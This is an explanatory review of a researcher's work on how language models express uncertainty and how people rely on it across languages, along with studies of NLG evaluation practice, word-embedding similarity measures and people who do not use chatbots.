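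The models also partly matched how speakers of each language express certainty. In Japanese, where speakers hedge more, 59% of GPT-4o's markers were weakeners. In German, 53% were strengtheners, compared with 42% in English.

To measure reliance, the team recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and each played half the game in English and half in the other language. The team left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weakeners in it. Players relied on strengtheners 65.42% of the time on average, with large differences between languages. They relied on every kind of marker, including weakeners, more in Japanese than in English. Readers therefore discount the extra hedging in Japanese, so it protects them less than it appears to.

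Rathi and colleagues multiply the overconfidence rate by the reliance rate to get an "overreliance risk". For GPT-4o, these rates average 15.22% and 65.42%, which gives a risk of about 10%, so roughly one confident answer in ten would be both wrong and relied on. Only the overconfidence average includes Mandarin. Across the four languages with both figures, the average risk is 9.4%.

| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese |
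|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthener answers that were wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Reliance on strengtheners | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |

Multiplying the two rates assumes that people use wrong confident answers as often as correct ones. That would be true if people couldn't tell them apart, as when players see only "I'm certain it's...". Real users see the whole answer and sometimes know the subject. The rates also come from different material, since the models answered exam questions and the people judged replies about capital cities.

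The measure also doesn't account for how often a model sounds certain. Weighting the risk by the share of GPT-4o's answers that had a strengthener gives a risk per answer of about 3.1% in English, 5.1% in German and at most 4.8% in Japanese, where no more than 41% of answers had one. German speakers then face more risk from strengtheners than Japanese speakers do, which reverses the order in the table. This calculation leaves out wrong answers that people use despite a hedge, which are a bigger concern in Japanese.

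### What Zhou proposes, and what other experiments suggest

*Relying on the Unreliable* ends with three recommendations. Models should hedge without being asked and keep plain statements for answers they are confident about. They should be able to use the full range of markers, which they might learn from podcasts, news transcripts and everyday conversation as well as written text. How confident a model must be before it uses a strengthener should depend on the use, with less confidence required for entertainment than for critical work. *Rel-A.I.* adds that developers should test how people act on a system's language before they release it.

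Independent evidence supports unprompted hedging, with some limits. Zhou and colleagues cite a 404-person experiment on medical questions in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but...", made people less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall. Accuracy seems to have improved because people accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker, statistically insignificant effects. Adding hedges without testing the wording could therefore achieve little.

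Hedging may also be unpopular. In *Rel-A.I.*, 74% of players were willing to work again with the confident agent, compared with 40% for the unconfident one. A company that makes its chatbot hedge could lose users to a rival whose chatbot sounds surer, unless people come to value the better decisions that honest hedging allows.

The call for a full range of markers fits less well with Zhou's own results. People differ most in how they interpret moderate markers, and the same person may read them differently depending on what else the agent says. The 2024 paper itself warns that using them heavily could cause confusion. A smaller set of markers that users reliably understand might work better than a full range.

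Relying on an answer requires higher accuracy when the answer is easier to check or a mistake would do more harm, so the threshold for reliance should vary by context. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people play a version of the Marvin game in the intended setting, then adjusting the model's prompts or training to suit how they respond. The researchers have not yet shown that these adjustments improve decisions.

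Reliance also depends on more than wording. Rathi and colleagues cite an experiment with 308 participants in which adding an explanation to a model's answer made people rely on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions give people something to judge an answer by, which Marvin's players lacked.

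A test before release also cannot show how people will behave after months of use. Hunter and colleagues propose reliance drills, which would let organisations check this by testing whether their staff can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. Unlike the games in *Rel-A.I.*, a drill has to show people the AI's answer.

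## What has Zhou studied besides uncertainty and reliance?

Apart from the early work on rumours, Zhou's other main papers are about how to evaluate machine-learning systems, how language models represent the meanings of words, and what people who don't use chatbots might want from them. Zhou is the first author of most of these papers.

### Evaluation

Websites use classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, to decide whether to remove a comment as toxic. Developers usually test a classifier by having several people label each comment and treating the majority vote as the correct answer. If six out of ten people call a comment toxic, a classifier that labels it toxic is scored as fully correct, although four of the ten disagree. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed scoring a classifier by the share of people who would agree with each decision.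 Zhou was the second of five authors.

Counting all ten votes unchanged would penalise the classifier for disagreeing with people's slips as well as their opinions. The team therefore estimated each person's primary label, the one they would give most often if they labelled the same comment repeatedly with no memory of earlier answers. The estimate uses data from people who labelled a comment twice. Suppose there are two possible labels and each answer has probability *p* of differing from the person's primary label. Two answers from one person conflict when exactly one is a slip, so the rate of conflict is *r* = 2*p*(1 - *p*). Solving for *p* gives (1 - √(1 - 2*r*)) / 2.

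The next step is to estimate how people would have voted without slips. If *t* is the true share of "toxic" opinions and *p* is the chance that a slip flips a vote, the observed share is *s* = *t*(1 - *p*) + (1 - *t*)*p*, which gives *t* = (*s* - *p*) / (1 - 2*p*). In a dataset of 1.8 million comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that split opinion about 60/40. That makes *p* about 0.176 and *t* about 0.65. The correction enlarges the majority a little, but about 35% of people still really disagree with it.

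This correction lowered the ROC AUC of a toxicity classifier with a popular design from 0.973 to 0.726. ROC AUC is roughly the chance that a classifier ranks a toxic comment above a non-toxic one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority vote scored only 0.734.

The imaginary classifier's scores are strictly a limit for any classifier only on accuracy, though Gordon and colleagues treat its other scores as limits too. ROC AUC measures how well a classifier ranks comments, so one that ranked them by the share of people who found them toxic could beat one that only gave the majority's yes or no. The real classifier slightly beat the imaginary one on recall, the share of toxic labels it caught, by 49.9% to 49.4%. The accuracy limits are still informative because they differ so much by task. They were 62.6% for judging the credibility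 of articles, 79.5% for rating adult content, 91.1% for recognising everyday images and 99.7% for telling apart the senses of a word.

The size of the drop also depends on how well the method estimates slips. When no annotator has labelled the same item twice, the team infers *p* from patterns across annotators. On the toxicity data, this raised the imaginary classifier's ROC AUC from 0.734 to 0.806. In a check on 577 comments that a single annotator had labelled at least three times, the correction removed only part of the error that slips cause, closing 27% of the gap to the ideal accuracy and 36% of the gap to the ideal ROC AUC.

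Generated text is harder to score than a yes-or-no label because many different sentences can be good answers. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), Zhou, Daumé and colleagues asked practitioners how they evaluate such text, through 18 interviews and a survey with 61 responses. Zhou was first author and wrote the paper with mentors from the Microsoft internship.

In the survey, 85% of respondents said they always or often used automatic metrics, which score text without a human reader, but only 50% considered them reliable. More than half (57%) regularly used metrics that came from a different task, such as BLEU, which began as a measure of machine translation.

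Human evaluation was just as common, at 89%, but the term covered practices ranging from paying crowd workers to researchers reading their own system's output. Of the 77% who regularly read outputs themselves, only 38% usually followed a formal method. Of those who used crowd workers, 47% regularly did so only for models that had already scored well on automatic metrics. They could therefore discard a model that people would have preferred before anyone had read its text. Only 30% regularly ran evaluations with users of a deployed system, and one interviewee said "usually I try not to think about [users]". Just 20% systematically measured problems of fairness and inclusion other than toxic language.

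The team recruited participants through its own contacts and social media, and most were researchers working on English. Even a random sample of 61 people would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The study is good evidence that these habits exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

Zhou has since co-authored two papers that introduce new tests. In *ELI-Why* (2025), Brihi Joshi and colleagues collected 13,400 "why" questions and had GPT-4 write explanations for elementary, high-school or graduate-school readers. People acting as teachers judged that GPT-4's explanations suited the intended level 50% of the time, compared with 79% for explanations that laypeople put together. People acting as learners found GPT-4's explanations 20% less suited to their needs, on average, than the laypeople's.

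*ReasonIF* (2026), with Yongchan Kwon as first author, tests whether models follow instructions in the reasoning they produce before an answer, such as which language to use or how much to write. The best open model tested complied in fewer than 25% of cases, and compliance fell as tasks got harder. Further training on this skill raised one model's score from 0.11 to 0.27.

### Word meaning

Some automatic metrics, such as BERTScore, compare the words of a generated text with those of a reference text by cosine similarity. A language model turns each occurrence of a word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. In BERT, a Google model from 2018, the list has 768 numbers and defines a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

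cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The result is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared cosine similarity with human judgements. One dataset had about 5,400 pairs of sentences that shared a word, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". Experts had marked whether the word meant the same thing in both. The team treated a cosine above 0.8 as "same meaning". Among the 10% of pairs with the most frequent words, experts had marked 54% as having the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above 0.8. Cosine similarity still underestimated similarity for frequent words after the team accounted for how many senses each word has.

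The likely reason is that the embeddings of frequent words are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, the team took ten occurrences and found the smallest sphere containing all ten embeddings. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

Zhou and colleagues explain the effect of this spread with a two-dimensional case. A circle of radius *r* with its centre at distance *d* from the origin spans an angle of 2 arcsin(*r*/*d*) when seen from the origin, so a larger circle at the same distance spans a wider angle. Suppose the circle holds one word's embeddings and a second word's embedding points towards the circle's edge. Only the embeddings within a fixed angle of that direction count as similar to the second word, and their share shrinks as the circle grows. The team notes that this does not explain why a frequent word seems less similar to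 itself in another sentence, the effect that the figures of 54% and 25% measure.

A simple correction, adding word frequency to a linear prediction of human similarity ratings, helped little: it raised the variation explained from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a later method that discounts each embedding's length according to the word's frequency and reports that this resolved the problem.

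Rare words have the opposite problem, because their embeddings look too similar to one another. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) examined this problem in country names. BERT has a single vocabulary entry for "France" but splits "Andorra" into "And" and "orra". Countries whose names were split into four or more pieces had an average GDP of $15 billion, compared with $431 billion for those with a single entry. Haiti's embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of 59 other countries, and France's with only 21. When the team hid a country's name in a Wikipedia sentence, BERT filled it in correctly 42% of the time for frequently mentioned countries and 26% of the time for rarely mentioned ones.

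How often a country's name appears in the training text had a correlation of 0.82 with its total GDP. Population may account for part of this link, since the measure isn't GDP per person. When prompted to name the poorest country in the world, BERT produced China, India and Brazil, which are all rich by total GDP. France and Haiti are a striking example of a fairly weak pattern, as the correlation between GDP and a country's average similarity to others was only -0.28.

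Training BERT further on 1,000 sentences about each of 20 countries improved its accuracy on those countries by 13% but lowered it by 3% on the others. Zhou and colleagues suggest that researchers define "representational guarantees", a minimum quality of representation for names that matter, but leave the design of these guarantees to others.

*Rethinking Word Similarity* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposed replacing cosine similarity with a measure called Word Confusion. A researcher chooses a set of words, such as "red", "green" and "blue", and trains a simple classifier to identify each one from its BERT embedding. The researcher then gives the classifier the embedding of a word outside the set, such as "burgundy". The probability the classifier assigns to "red" serves as the similarity of "burgundy" to "red". Unlike cosine similarity, this measure can differ by direction, as human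 judgements do. For example, people find "cat" more similar to "animal" than "animal" to "cat".

On three standard datasets, Word Confusion's correlation with human ratings was 0.05 to 0.13 higher than cosine similarity's. The team compared it with plain cosine similarity, without adjustments known to improve it. These overall scores also can't show whether Word Confusion treats frequent words more fairly.

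The paper's main example is the French word "révolution". Dan Edelstein, a co-author and scholar of French history, helped test the theory that the word first referred mainly to action by the people and later to action by the state. The team trained classifiers on words for the people, such as "peuple", and words for the state, such as "gouvernement", using parliamentary speeches from different points between 1789 and 1793. In the speeches from 1789, the classifier mostly linked "révolution" with the people. It linked "counter-revolution" with the state in those from 1792, and "révolution" itself with the state by 1793.

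Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fight against counter-revolutionaries gave the word its new meaning. The order of events is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, and they ask historians to check the idea by other methods. The result may also depend on which words are used to represent the people and the state. The team tried several sets of words and saw no drastic changes, but did not test this systematically.

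### People who do not use chatbots

The 2022 study of evaluation raised the concern that designing for existing users can exclude people if those users differ from the wider population. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić et al., 2025) applies this concern to chatbots. Developers learn what to improve from chat logs, ratings and user studies, which come mostly from people who already use chatbots. Zhou and colleagues argue that relying on this data neglects tasks that matter to everyone else and could widen existing inequalities. They accept that many people have good reasons to avoid chatbots, but they want non-use to be a choice. Zhou was first author of the paper, which appeared in Findings of the ACL in 2026.

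The paper defines non-adopters as people who never use a chatbot or use one only once every couple of months. For the first of two case studies, the team interviewed 23 non-adopters, aged 20 to 67, in nine US states and showed them ChatGPT. For the second, 136 non-adopters and 94 regular users filled in an online survey that included a question about their three most important kinds of task.

Many interviewees wanted to learn to use chatbots but had nobody to teach them. More than half mentioned domestic work, including planning tasks such as coordinating schedules and keeping a project within budget. Others needed advice that fitted their circumstances, such as on pensions, insurance or immigration. Some struggled with typing or online forms, and one had left a nursing degree partly because they were uncomfortable with computers.

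The team derived a new reasoning task, "sensemaking", from these needs. In their example, a person having surgery in a week asks how to change daily routines until then to reduce discomfort and the risk of injury. The model has to make a plan, find relevant information and teach the person over several turns. Evaluators would then ask whether the person felt in control and understood the situation better. Like *Rel-A.I.*, this test shifts attention from the model's text to its effect on people. The paper outlines the test but does not run it on any model.

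The survey supports some of the claims about needs better than others. Non-adopters were over four times as likely as regular users to put physical tasks in their top three, and that difference is far too large to be chance. They were also 60% more likely to choose caregiving, but a gap that size would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and the team compared several kinds of task, which makes a chance result more likely. Help with technology features prominently in the interviews, but it was a higher priority for regular users than for non-adopters. People who consider a task important also may not want a chatbot's help with it.

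The participants may not be typical non-adopters either. All of them had internet access and could use a computer or phone. The survey recruited them through Prolific, where the team found that fewer than 5% of 500 US participants had never used a chatbot. That is a reason for caution about the crowd workers who rate models' answers, but it also means that the survey's non-adopters came from an unusually online population. The survey found smaller differences by age than by education, whereas Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 61% of adults under 30 used ChatGPT, compared with only 19% of those aged 65 and over.

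In the paper, Zhou and colleagues say that non-adopters are a majority of Americans, citing a June 2025 figure that 66% had never used ChatGPT. By February 2026 the share who did not use it had fallen to 56%, although Pew had also changed the question. In the same survey, about half of adults never used any chatbot (Pew Research Center, 2026). Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found much higher use in May 2026, when 65% of adults said they had used a language model in the past week. Whether non-adopters are still a majority therefore depends on the survey and on whether they include occasional users, as they do in Zhou and colleagues' definition.

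Pew's results also complicate the claim that obstacles hold back many non-adopters. Lack of interest was the most common major reason non-users gave for not using chatbots, cited by 60% of them, according to *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026). Most did not expect to try one within a year. Some may be uninterested because today's chatbots offer little that they need, which would support Zhou and colleagues' argument. Others may not want a chatbot however well it works. The interviews cannot show how large each group is, and people who volunteer for an hour-long video call about technology are probably more curious about it than most.
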